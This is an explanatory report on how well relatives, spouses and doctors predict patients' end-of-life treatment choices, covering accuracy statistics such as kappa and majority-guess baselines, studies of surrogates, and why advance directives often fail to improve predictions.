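# How accurately people predict another person's preferences, and what follows for learning values from proxies

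## What it means to predict a preference accurately

Doctors often have to treat people who cannot say what they want. For example, a woman in her seventies is unconscious after a severe stroke and cannot breathe well enough on her own. A ventilator could keep her alive, but she left no written instructions, so the doctors ask her son whether she would want it. His answer, which may determine whether she lives, is a prediction of another person's preference.

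*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 35% of stroke patients have thinking or language difficulties that prevent them from consenting to emergency treatment. If a patient has not named a decision maker, most American states direct doctors to the family, in a fixed order of relationship. Since the 1990s, medical researchers have measured how often relatives correctly predict what the patient would choose, and psychologists have run similar tests with couples, friends and strangers. AI developers face a related problem when they train a model on the judgments of people other than its users.

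### Choices, values and the people who stand in

A preference is a person's ranking of options. Medical researchers mostly observe it as a stated choice between accepting and refusing a treatment. A value is a more general and lasting concern, such as independence or long life, that helps explain many preferences. Knowing a person's values is not always enough to predict their preferences. A woman who values her independence might accept a ventilator for a week if she was likely to walk out of the hospital, but refuse it if she would need it permanently.

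A proxy is any source that stands in for the person's own present answer, such as a relative, a document, a statistic or a trained model. A surrogate is a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. The son in the example is his mother's surrogate, and he is also the doctors' proxy for her answer.

The legal rule of substituted judgment requires a surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces this rule to respect for autonomy and contrasts it with the best interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient. On the orthodox legal view, a surrogate uses the best interests standard only when too little is known about the patient's wishes and values to work out what the patient would have chosen.

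The two standards, what a person would choose and what would be good for them, often agree, since getting what we value is a large part of what is good for us, but they can conflict. Suppose the son remembers his mother saying, after she visited a friend in intensive care, that she never wanted machines to keep her going. He may predict from this that she would refuse the ventilator. He may also judge that the ventilator would be good for her, because he believes she has a fair chance of recovery and would be glad of the extra years.

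Not all surrogates follow the legal rule. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* said they would not use a tool that predicts patients' preferences, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Researchers measure accuracy against the patient's own choice, so a surrogate who decides this way may make a defensible decision and still count as a poor predictor. Whether an accurate prediction should settle the decision is a separate dispute.

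### The standard test

The usual experiment uses pairs of people, one who can still speak for themselves and one who might have to decide for them. The researcher describes an imaginary illness to the first person and asks which treatments they would want. The second person predicts the answers without hearing them, and the researcher counts how many predictions match.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes 16 studies of this design, in which surrogates were right about 68% of the time on average. In one scenario, the patient had been in a coma for some months after a major stroke, depended on a breathing machine and was unlikely to wake, and the surrogate had to predict whether the patient would want doctors to attempt revival if the heart stopped. More than nine in ten of the scenarios in these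 studies concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life. The method has hardly changed since. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 studies of how well surrogates know patients' wishes, and all but one of them had obtained the patients' preferences with written scenarios or a structured questionnaire.

Accurate prediction matters most for incapacitated patients, but they cannot give the answers needed to score a prediction. Waiting for them to recover would not solve the problem, because many do not recover and those who do would answer with hindsight. Researchers therefore ask people who are healthy, or at least lucid, about an imagined illness and treat their answers as correct.

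It is uncertain how much this substitution distorts the results, or in which direction. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the test overstates surrogates' accuracy, because in a real emergency they would also have to cope with grief, stress and unfamiliar medical facts. Broström argues in *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), a thesis in medical ethics, that the test may be unfair to surrogates. Substituted judgment concerns what the patient would decide now if competent, which no one can observe. The rule also doesn't specify whether to imagine the patient as she was last month or at the height of her powers, or whether she is frightened or calm. Broström thinks the surrogate should imagine her deciding under good conditions, well informed and after proper reflection, whereas a research volunteer may be giving a quick answer to a question she has never considered. A surrogate could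 fail to predict that answer but still be right about what she would decide after reflection. Broström and Mats Johansson state their conclusion in the title of a later article, *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments* (2009).

The logic holds, but it supports surrogates less than the title suggests. It implies that neither a match nor a mismatch in the test proves whether a surrogate would decide rightly. A son who cannot predict what his mother says today, which anyone can check, also needs some other reason to be confident about what she would say on ideal reflection. The test measures something narrower than substituted judgment, but it is still the most direct evidence available on whether surrogates know what the patient wants.

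Measured accuracy also depends on how studies score surrogates who say they are unsure. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, found that a significant number of studies had counted such replies as predictions that the patient would want treatment, on the grounds that hospitals treat by default. An unsure reply is then scored as correct if the patient wants treatment and as an error if the patient does not, even though the surrogate made no prediction.

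### Accuracy and its baselines

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the person's own answer. It is easy to misread because a predictor can score well without knowing anything about the person. If nine people in ten want antibiotics for pneumonia, someone who always predicts "yes" will be right nine times in ten.

The majority guess predicts that everyone wants what most people want. It is a natural baseline for surrogates, because a surrogate is supposed to know something about the person that an opinion poll doesn't show. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) applied it to 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, who stated their preferences for four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. The patients' chosen surrogates predicted these preferences no more accurately than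 the majority guess did.

Another correction is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond what the two parties' overall rates of saying yes and no would produce by chance. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, set out the calculation:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

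Chance agreement is the product of the two parties' rates of saying yes plus the product of their rates of saying no. Kappa is 1 when the parties always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

### A worked example: 96% agreement in a stroke study

In the summer of 2011, Bryant and colleagues interviewed 200 pairs of people in the emergency department of the University of Michigan Hospital. Each pair was a patient and a relative, partner or friend who might act as the patient's surrogate. The patients' average age was 46, and none had come in for a stroke. In the first of four scenarios, the patient has a stroke and can have either tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment.

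| | Patient says yes to tPA | Patient says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate says yes | 191 (95.5%) | 4 (2%) | 195 |
| Surrogate says no | 4 (2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 5 |
| Total | 195 | 5 | 200 |

The patients' and surrogates' answers match in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96%. Both groups said yes 97.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.975 × 0.975 for two yeses plus 0.025 × 0.025 for two noes, or 95.1%, which is about 190 pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or 0.18 using unrounded figures.

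The majority guess does better than the surrogates. Saying yes for everyone would have been right for 195 patients, or 97.5%. Compared with that guess, a surrogate who says no gains a match if right and loses one if wrong. Five surrogates said no, and one was right and four were wrong, so the surrogates had three fewer matches overall.

The surrogates had a higher kappa than a predictor who always says yes, whose kappa is exactly zero, even though always saying yes was more accurate. The surrogates' predictions of refusal carried a little information, since one in five was correct, while only one in forty patients overall would refuse. But the other four in five were wrong, so changing all of these predictions to yes would have made the surrogates more accurate.

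Even the kappa of 0.18 depends on very few answers. It would have been about 0.35 if one of the four surrogates who wrongly said yes had said no, and slightly below zero if the one who correctly said no had said yes. With only five patients refusing the drug, we can hardly tell from this scenario whether surrogates can recognise a patient who would refuse. Surrogates could have reached 96% by knowing the patients well or by knowing only that most people want treatment for a stroke.

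The 96% is also difficult to interpret as predictive skill because surrogates could have answered with the choice they themselves would make. Bryant and colleagues gave surrogates the scenarios in the same words as the patients, then asked how certain they were that the patient had made the same choice. If a surrogate and a patient both wanted an effective drug, their answers would match even if the surrogate hadn't thought about the patient.

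### Is kappa too harsh?

Bryant and colleagues reject the low kappa as a description of their results, citing the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite high agreement because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Kowalska and colleagues demonstrate this effect with two examiners who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, nearly all of them fit, but kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that fit and unfit eyes were about equally common, keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. Comparing kappas across questions therefore requires looking at how lopsided the answers were.

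As an alternative, Bryant and colleagues report Kilem Gwet's AC1 statistic, which is 0.96 for the tPA scenario. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) explains the difference. Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement as if both parties always guessed at their own usual rates, so raters get no credit for correctly recognising that most cases are positive. In Gwet's model, raters guess only on hard cases. For the tPA answers, chance agreement is 95.1% under Cohen's formula and 4.9% under Gwet's.

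Gwet's assumption may well be the better one for two vets grading eyes, since knowing that most eyes are healthy is part of a vet's competence. But any doctor already knows that most people accept a clot-dissolving drug, and a surrogate's role is to tell the doctor how this patient differs from most people. AC1 cannot measure that knowledge here, since a predictor who said yes for all 200 patients would have an AC1 of 0.97 by the same formula, slightly higher than the surrogates' score.

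The other three scenarios make the comparison easier because the patients disagreed more with each other. In one, they chose between tPA and a procedure to remove the clot. In the other two, they chose between tPA and entering a clinical trial, either a standard trial or an adaptive one, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better as results arrive. The majority guesses below follow from the patients' own answers.

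| Option offered | Surrogates' accuracy | Majority guess | Kappa | Surrogates' certainty (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA instead of no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 8.4 |
| Clot removal instead of tPA | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 8.0 |
| Standard trial instead of tPA | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 7.8 |
| Adaptive trial instead of tPA | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 7.5 |

Guessing the majority answer is more accurate than the surrogates in every scenario, with 81% accuracy across all four compared with their 76.5%. But the majority answer comes from the same patients being predicted, which gives it an advantage a real predictor would lack. This hardly matters for tPA, because nobody would have guessed the majority wrongly, but someone might have done so for the adaptive trial, where 58% of patients said yes.

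Bryant and colleagues conclude that surrogates predict well for standard treatments and less well for research, but most of the decline comes from the patients being more divided. Surrogates' accuracy falls by 47 points from the top of the table to the bottom, and the accuracy of guessing the majority answer falls by almost 40. Kappa is close to zero throughout, so there is little sign that surrogates knew the individual patient much better in the first scenario than in the last. Their confidence barely changed. On the adaptive trial, they still put their certainty at 7.5 out of 10, although their answers matched the patients' about as often as a coin toss would.

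## How well relatives and doctors predict treatment choices

The stroke interviews in Michigan covered four choices at one hospital. The most widely used general estimate of surrogates' accuracy comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: a systematic review* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which combines the 16 studies mentioned earlier. Together, those studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 imagined scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, an average of about 7.5 per pair.

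### One wrong answer in three

The average accuracy of 68% had a 95% credible interval of 63% to 72%, meaning that the true average has a 95% chance of lying in that range, given the data and the statistical model. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that this result undermines the usual reason for relying on surrogates, that they can predict what the patient would want.

Surrogates were 79% accurate when patients considered treatment in their current health, but only 58% accurate for dementia and stroke. The lower accuracy may be a concern because people with dementia or a severe stroke are among those most likely to need a surrogate. However, patients may also agree with each other more about treatment in their current health, so surrogates could predict those choices more accurately without knowing the patient any better.

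Later studies don't find dementia consistently harder to predict than other conditions. A 2024 review of dementia planning by Clayton and colleagues lists a study of 235 pairs by Bravo and colleagues, in which surrogates were 71% accurate for severe dementia and 36% accurate for stroke. Accuracy also varies with the treatment. In a smaller study in the same review, by Ayalon and colleagues, surrogates imagining a patient with dementia were right 72% of the time about resuscitation and 68% about a feeding tube.

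In the 2006 review, surrogates chosen by the patient were right 69% of the time, and those assigned by law 68%. Patients may choose a surrogate for reasons other than how well that person knows their wishes, such as trust, and many would choose the husband, wife or child whom the law would have appointed anyway.

The 68% figure is also limited by the studies behind it, which all used imagined illnesses, often described so briefly that a patient and a surrogate could picture quite different things. Replies of "uncertain" counted as accepting treatment. The review gives no kappa or majority guess, so we can't tell how many correct predictions required any knowledge of the patient. Smucker and colleagues found that surrogates did no better than the majority guess, which suggests the number may be small.

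### How much the unsure answers matter

A large study of American married couples shows how much the scoring of unsure answers can change the result. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2009) examined the errors people make when they report what their husband or wife would want. Clayton and colleagues report that, among 2,750 couples, spouses were right 87% of the time if the illness impaired the patient's mind and 74% if it caused severe pain.

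Clayton and colleagues also list a 2008 paper by Moorman with the same number of couples but lower accuracy, between 62% and 77%. In that paper, 12% to 22% of spouses were wrong and another 11% to 16% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure spouses raises the 77% to 77 ÷ (77 + 12), or 87%, and the 62% to 62 ÷ (62 + 22), or 74%. These match the 2009 figures, so the two papers appear to describe the same answers.

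Both scores are valid. The higher one measures how often spouses are right when they make a prediction, and the lower one measures how often a doctor who asks the spouse will get a correct answer. Reviews that combine studies with different scoring rules therefore average different quantities. The difference of 10 to 12 points between the scores is larger than many of the differences between groups of surrogates that researchers have tried to explain.

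### Has accuracy changed since 2006?

The 2006 figure appears to be the latest pooled estimate. Clayton and colleagues found a median accuracy of 71% across studies that included patients with dementia or asked people to imagine it. The middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%.

This doesn't show that surrogates have improved. Some of the studies date from the 1990s, and a median gives a study of a few pairs the same weight as one of thousands. Both ends of the range come from a single experiment by Volandes and colleagues, with 14 pairs. All eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard the disease described, which would be two people out of six. The median also combines yes-or-no questions about treatment with questionnaires about how much different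 things matter to the patient, which leave more ways to be wrong. Clayton and colleagues found nothing in the literature that would let them call 71% high or low.

A more informative recent source is a Swiss survey of couples. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed the answers of 667 people aged 50 or over, who stated their own wishes for the end of life and then what they thought their partner wanted. Three of the questions concerned treatment:

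- whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped in their current health
- whether they would forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them incapacitated and doctors thought recovery of their capacity unlikely
- whether they would accept reduced awareness as the price of relief from unbearable symptoms

Partners did best on life-prolonging measures, where 81% were right, 8% were wrong and the rest said they had no idea. Meier and colleagues suggest that partners are relatively well informed, or in agreement, about decisions that directly affect how long someone lives. Agreement is the likelier explanation, because 94.6% of the respondents wanted to forgo these measures. A stranger who predicted "forgo" for everyone would have been right more often than the partners, even counting only the partners who made a prediction, about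 91% of whom were right.

Opinion was more divided on the other two questions. About 63% wanted resuscitation and 59% would accept reduced awareness, and more than a quarter of partners gave the wrong answer to each. Partners averaged 1.9 correct answers across all three questions, while always guessing the majority answer would have averaged about 2.2. Part of the gap arises because "no idea" scored zero. When partners made a prediction, they were right about 74% of the time, close to the 72% that guessing the majority answer would have given over the whole sample.

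Meier and colleagues also asked about broader concerns, such as avoiding being a burden, which are closer to values than treatment choices are. People rated how important each of 11 concerns was to their partner on a four-point scale. On average, they matched the partner's exact rating on 5.1 concerns and correctly judged whether the partner considered the concern important on 8.6. They were least accurate about choosing where to die, with 42% misjudging whether it was important to their partner. Only 7.5% misjudged the importance of living without pain, which nearly everyone wants.

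These figures may be somewhat too high because, as Meier and colleagues acknowledge, some couples may have filled in their paper questionnaires together.

### Do doctors predict any better?

When there is no family to ask, or the family disagrees, a doctor may have to judge what the patient would want. Patients tend to think their doctors can do this. Seckler and colleagues (1991), in *Substituted judgment*, asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and whether they would want it if they had progressive dementia. They then asked a close relative and the patient's regular doctor the same questions about the patient. Most patients expected their doctor (90%) and their relative (87%) to represent their wishes accurately.

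Actual agreement ranged from 59% to 88%, and kappa never exceeded 0.3 for either relatives or doctors. Few of the patients could have based their confidence on a conversation, since only 16% had discussed resuscitation with the relative and 7% with the doctor.

In *Physicians Predictions of Elderly Outpatients’ Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Druley, Ditto and colleagues (1993) had 17 doctors at a family practice clinic in Akron, Ohio, predict what 57 of their patients would want if they were in a coma with little chance of recovery, and if they had advanced dementia. The patients were 72 years old on average and had seen their doctor about 13 times. A week after predicting, the doctor interviewed the patient and learned the real answer. The majority guesses in this table are based on the patients' answers.

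| Treatment and condition | Doctors' accuracy | Majority guess (refuse) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation, coma | 72% | 79% | 0.10 |
| Artificial feeding, coma | 61% | 74% | 0.05 |
| Resuscitation, dementia | 75% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Artificial feeding, dementia | 61% | 74% | 0.12 |

As a group, the doctors knew roughly how many patients would refuse. In the coma scenario, for instance, they predicted that 10 of the 57 would want resuscitation, and 12 did. But they couldn't tell which ones would refuse. None of the kappas differed reliably from zero. The doctors were right 67% of the time, while predicting refusal for everyone would have been right 77% of the time.

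Neither seniority nor a longer relationship with the patient made predictions more accurate. Doctors in training were right 71% of the time and their teachers 61%, but there were only four teachers, and most of the difference came from the question about resuscitation in dementia.

Finding out the patients' answers did help. In their first interview, doctors were right on fewer than half of the four questions. By their third, they were right on 80%, and they stayed near that level. Druley and colleagues conclude that experience of these conversations improves doctors' ability to predict. However, the more patients a doctor had interviewed, the more often the doctor predicted that the next one would refuse artificial feeding, while the patients' own preferences did not change. A doctor who learned only that most elderly patients refuse would improve in the same way, up to about 77% accuracy.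 The doctors may therefore have become better at predicting patients in general without getting to know any particular patient better. The later interviews also involved few doctors, since the average doctor saw only three patients.

It is unclear whether relatives predict better than doctors. Meier and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that surrogates may still be more accurate. The doctors' 67% in Akron and the relatives' 68% in the 2006 review can hardly be compared, because the questions and patients were different. Seckler and colleagues had both groups make predictions for the same patients, and neither did well.

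Recent evidence on doctors mostly concerns what they record or order, which doesn't directly test how well they predict. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026), a review of intensive care, cites a study in several hospitals in which care orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed preferences only 30% of the time. An order may not match because the doctor misjudged the patient, because nobody asked, or because the record was out of date.

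### Do surrogates ask for too much treatment?

Many writers believe that surrogates' mistakes all go the same way, with families requesting more treatment than patients want. If that were true, doctors could correct for the mistakes. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive care than patients wanted.

The evidence on predictions is less consistent. In Akron, doctors wrongly predicted that a patient would want treatment about as often as they wrongly predicted a refusal. The largest imbalance was for artificial feeding in dementia, where 25% of predictions erred towards treatment and 14% against it. But Druley and colleagues counted 21 of the doctors' answers there as predicting acceptance, and 12 of those were "unsure". Scoring the "unsure" answers differently might have removed or reversed the imbalance.

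Surrogates can also be more cautious than the patient. In the Michigan stroke study, 34 surrogates refused a standard clinical trial that the patient would have joined, and 18 accepted one that the patient would have refused. Bryant and colleagues note that earlier studies of research participation found the same tendency.

Part of the confusion arises because surrogates are sometimes asked to predict what a patient would choose and sometimes asked to choose for the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) tested the two separately in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*. They asked 153 British people in relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness with one burdensome treatment. If the treatment worked, the patient would return to their current health. If it failed, the patient would survive but be bedbound in one scenario and unaware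 in the other. Without treatment, the patient would die. The researchers lowered the chance of success from 90% to 10% in steps and recorded the point at which each person stopped accepting treatment. Each participant did this once for themselves, once on their partner's behalf, and once to predict what their partner would choose.

People predicted that their partner would stop accepting treatment at about the same odds as they would themselves. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted treatment at odds nearly five percentage points worse than they thought the partner would accept, and nearly seven points worse than they would accept for themselves. Batteux and colleagues never asked the partners, so we can't tell from the experiment whose predictions were right. Still, it shows that people may choose more treatment for a partner than they believe the partner wants. Correcting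 their beliefs would not remove that part of the difference between what they choose and what the partner wants.

In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), the same researchers had older couples make such decisions for each other and then interviewed them. The participants believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put aside their own.

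Relatives' wishes for a patient are easily confused with their predictions of what the patient would choose. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* (Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues, 2026) compared 218 patients with 324 people whom the patients had named to speak for them, mostly husbands and children. When asked about receiving treatment until one is satisfied, family members said what care they themselves would want the patient to have, rather than predicting her answer. About 30% of patients wanted this treatment, compared with 55% of family members. When patient and family disagreed, the family wanted the treatment in 88.5% of cases.

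The questions about values did ask for predictions, and the errors were also lopsided. Family members overestimated how many patients cared about living longer (52% of family members predicted this, against 37% of patients who said it). They underestimated how many cared about remaining independent in daily life (65% against 88%) and about not being a burden to the family (52% against 74%). Hara and colleagues' count of disagreements slightly exaggerates the imbalance because it treats a family as endorsing an item if any member did. The percentages here avoid this problem because they count each family member's answer separately.

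Hara and colleagues used an unvalidated questionnaire at a single hospital, but their finding on independence fits a pattern in dementia research. Several of the studies listed by Clayton and colleagues found that caregivers underestimate how much importance patients place on their own concerns. In one, by Whitlatch and colleagues, caregivers could generally tell what the patient cared about but underrated the importance of 16 of 24 items.

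Families don't always want more treatment than patients do. *Patient–Caregiver Treatment Preference Discordance and Its Association With Caregiving Burden and Esteem* (2021) compared 285 patients' preferences for their care with those of their caregivers. Of the patients, 39% wanted care to focus on extending life, versus 23% of the caregivers. Most caregivers preferred a middle course. A doctor who routinely discounted families' requests for treatment would therefore correct some errors and introduce others.

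### Does a confident surrogate predict better?

A doctor who can't check a surrogate's prediction against the patient's answer can still ask how sure the surrogate is. This would be useful if confident surrogates were right more often.

In the Swiss survey, more than 80% of people said they knew their partner's wishes "rather well" or "very well". After adjusting for age, education, health and other characteristics, Meier and colleagues found that people who said "very well" about medical treatment got about half a question more right out of three than those who admitted to knowing little. That is a worthwhile difference of 17 percentage points in accuracy. People who said "rather well" were nearly as accurate, so the answers were useful mainly for distinguishing people who claimed some knowledge from those who claimed almost none.

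Even this may overstate how well people can judge their own predictions. On the treatment questions, people could answer that they had no idea, which scored the same as a mistake. Those who thought they knew little presumably chose that answer more often, which would lower their scores even if they could have guessed as well as anyone else. On the 11 broader concerns, where everyone had to give a rating, the advantage of knowing one's partner "very well" fell to two-thirds of a question out of 11, or six percentage points. Among people who believed they knew their partner's wishes, 42% were wrong about whether the partner cared about choosing where to die, the same proportion as in the whole sample.

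Other studies found less of a connection between surrogates' confidence and their accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that only 35% of surrogates for African-American dialysis patients agreed with the patient about the goals of care at the end of life. Their agreement had little association with their confidence in making decisions. Bryant and colleagues are more optimistic, taking the Michigan surrogates' lower certainty about the adaptive trial as a sign that surrogates have some sense of how reliable they are. But that difference was less than one point out of ten, and it was between questions, so it doesn't help a doctor judge which of two surrogates answering the same question is more likely to be right.

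Confidence may instead reflect how familiar the subject feels. In their 2019 experiment, Batteux and colleagues found that people who had talked with their partner about the end of life felt they knew the partner's wishes better, and those who felt this were more confident that they had decided correctly. They were no more likely than others to choose what they had predicted their partner would want.

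## What advance directives add to a prediction

If relatives and doctors often guess wrong, people could write down their wishes in advance. An advance directive is a document in which a person states treatment wishes, or names a surrogate, before losing the capacity to decide. Americans usually call a document that states wishes a living will and one that names a surrogate a durable power of attorney for health care, and some forms combine them. The federal Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 requires most health care organisations to tell patients that they have a right to make an advance directive.

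A power of attorney determines who will predict the patient's choice, but it doesn't make the prediction easier. In the 2006 review, surrogates chosen by patients were hardly more accurate than those assigned by law. A living will should help more, because the surrogate can read what the patient wanted.

### How an instruction can fail

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills have failed as public policy. For a living will to work, they write, a person must have one, decide what treatment she would want, and state this clearly. The document must then reach the people making the decision, who must understand and follow it. Their discussion implies that the instructions must also cover the situation that arises. Because all six conditions must hold, fairly reliable steps can still produce an unreliable result. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently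 of the others, a living will would work only about 26% of the time.

Many people never write an advance directive. Fagerlin and Schneider estimate that 18% of Americans had a living will, and amednews' *Defective directives?* (2009) puts the figure at 29%. In a study of dialysis patients, all thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Some people put off writing one, but others would rather leave the decision to someone they trust. In SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill patients, 78% preferred to have their family and doctor make the final decision about resuscitation rather than have their own stated preferences followed.

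People who do write instructions often know little about the treatments. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) asked 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over how likely a 70-year-old was to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%. Only 9.3% chose the correct range, 0–25%, from the four offered, fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

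The people who chose correctly were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation for themselves, after adjustment for age, health and other characteristics. A survey can't show that knowing the odds caused the refusals, since people who dislike intensive treatment may also take more interest in how often it fails. But in earlier experiments, doctors told patients the odds before asking for their preferences, and most of the patients then declined resuscitation. At least some of the people who request resuscitation in their living wills would probably not do so if they understood it better.

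Misunderstandings about the law could distort instructions about ventilators in the opposite direction, because someone who believes that doctors can never switch off a ventilator might refuse even a few days on one. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a survey in Oregon in which only 46% of people knew that patients may legally stop life-sustaining treatment, even though the state had recently held two referendums on assisted suicide.

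The wording of a question can also change the answer. In another study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 201 elderly people considered different descriptions of the same treatment. They chose it 12% of the time when the description was negative, 18% when it used the wording of an existing advance directive, and 30% when it was positive. More than three-quarters changed their minds at least once. A living will records the answer to one version of the question, and the person might have answered another version differently. Preferences also change with time and illness, so even a well-informed instruction can go out of date.

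Doctors could correct some of these misunderstandings, but their conversations with patients are short. Tulsky and colleagues recorded experienced doctors discussing advance directives with patients who were over 65 or seriously ill. The median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the patient spoke for 1.7 of them. Doctors mostly described hopeless cases or ones where the patient would recover with treatment. They said little about the uncertain cases in between, which are more common, though all the patients thought their doctor had explained things well.

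### Putting a wish into words

A person with a clear and informed wish still has to express it. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the most common answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

Fagerlin and Schneider describe three generations of advance directive forms. The first contained general statements that could mean almost anything. The second were detailed questionnaires, which asked people about more treatments and illnesses than they could understand. The third was the "values history", in which the patient describes broad beliefs and the surrogate infers specific answers from them. Making the statements more detailed leaves the surrogate less to guess but requires the patient to predict her illness.

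A similar problem with property wills is easier to handle, because they have advantages that a doctor reading a living will at two in the morning lacks. Most people have few plausible heirs, and lawyers both write and interpret the documents, using phrases whose meaning courts have settled over centuries. If a property will is still unclear, the court applies a default rule.

Even precise wording may not fit the patient's eventual illness. *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning* (Sudore and Fried, 2010) gives the example of a patient with lung cancer who decides against a ventilator and then has an attack of heart failure, which doctors could treat successfully with a short period of ventilation. The patient probably had the cancer in mind, but the instruction, read literally, would also rule out ventilation for the heart failure. Living wills also tend to focus on dramatic technology,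 whereas surrogates often face more ordinary decisions, such as whether to keep sending a relative with dementia to hospital for antibiotics. According to amednews, 64% of dying patients' living wills do not cover the patient's medical situation.

### Getting the document to the bedside

Lawyers draw up about half of all living wills, and 62% of patients never give theirs to their doctor. Among the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a directive before admission, 26% recorded it accurately and 16% contained the form. In another study, 35% of nursing home residents who moved to a hospital had their living wills with them. This research dates from the 1990s, and electronic records may since have made the documents easier to find. Fagerlin and Schneider consider getting living wills to the hospital the most fixable of the problems, but they think fixing it would cost too much.

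In *Role of Written Advance Directives in Decision Making*, Teno, Stevens and colleagues (1998) studied five academic medical centres and, as Fagerlin and Schneider recount, found no evidence that any doctor had decided alone to disregard a directive. Instead, many instructions were too vague to apply, and some relatives were absent or too overwhelmed to argue for them. Doctors and families also did not think the directive applied until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then further treatment looked pointless with or without a document. Recognising that point is difficult. On the day before they die, half of heart failure patients are still given at least a 50% chance of living another six months.

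Readers also disagree about what an instruction permits. One study presented doctors with a named surrogate, an earlier conversation with the patient and a directive about specific treatments. All the doctors were willing to withhold resuscitation, but only 82% would withhold artificial feeding and 80% would withhold antibiotics.

Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that living wills do not affect care. In one study they cite, critically ill patients with and without directives had similar numbers of tests and operations and similar stays in intensive care. If some directives led to more treatment and others to less, the effects could cancel out in these averages. But most living wills ask for less treatment, so if doctors often followed them, patients with directives should have received less on average.

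One of their findings also counts against powers of attorney, which they recommend as an alternative. In 30 of 39 cases in which an incapacitated patient had a living will on record, the person acting as surrogate was not the one the patient had appointed. Patients can name a surrogate much more easily than they can write a treatment plan, but hospitals can overlook either one.

### Do surrogates predict better with a directive?

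An experiment can remove most of these obstacles by ensuring that the patient completes a directive and the surrogate reads it. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, did this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates, mostly spouses or children. The sample and the questions, which covered four treatments in nine illnesses, match those of Smucker and colleagues, so the two papers probably describe the same people.

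The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of five groups:

- The surrogate predicted without any directive.
- The surrogate first read a directive about treatments in particular illnesses.
- The surrogate read that directive and discussed it with the patient.
- The surrogate first read a directive about the patient's values.
- The surrogate read the values directive and discussed it with the patient.

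None of the trial's four interventions significantly improved surrogates' accuracy for any illness or treatment. According to Fagerlin and Schneider's *Enough*, surrogates without a directive were right about 70% of the time, and those who read one did no better. The trial, which Fagerlin helped run, is the strongest evidence in *Enough* because it tested directives under much better conditions than a hospital would offer.

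With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial could still have missed a small benefit. Clayton and colleagues list a study of 249 married couples that used a similar questionnaire and found a standard deviation of 15 to 17 percentage points in surrogates' individual accuracy. If accuracy varied as much in this trial, a comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of about five points. The trial would probably have detected a rise from 70% to 80%, but it might have missed a rise of three points.

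The 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues similarly put surrogates' accuracy at 71% with prior discussion and 74% without it. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the three-point gap is too small to suggest that discussion made surrogates less accurate.

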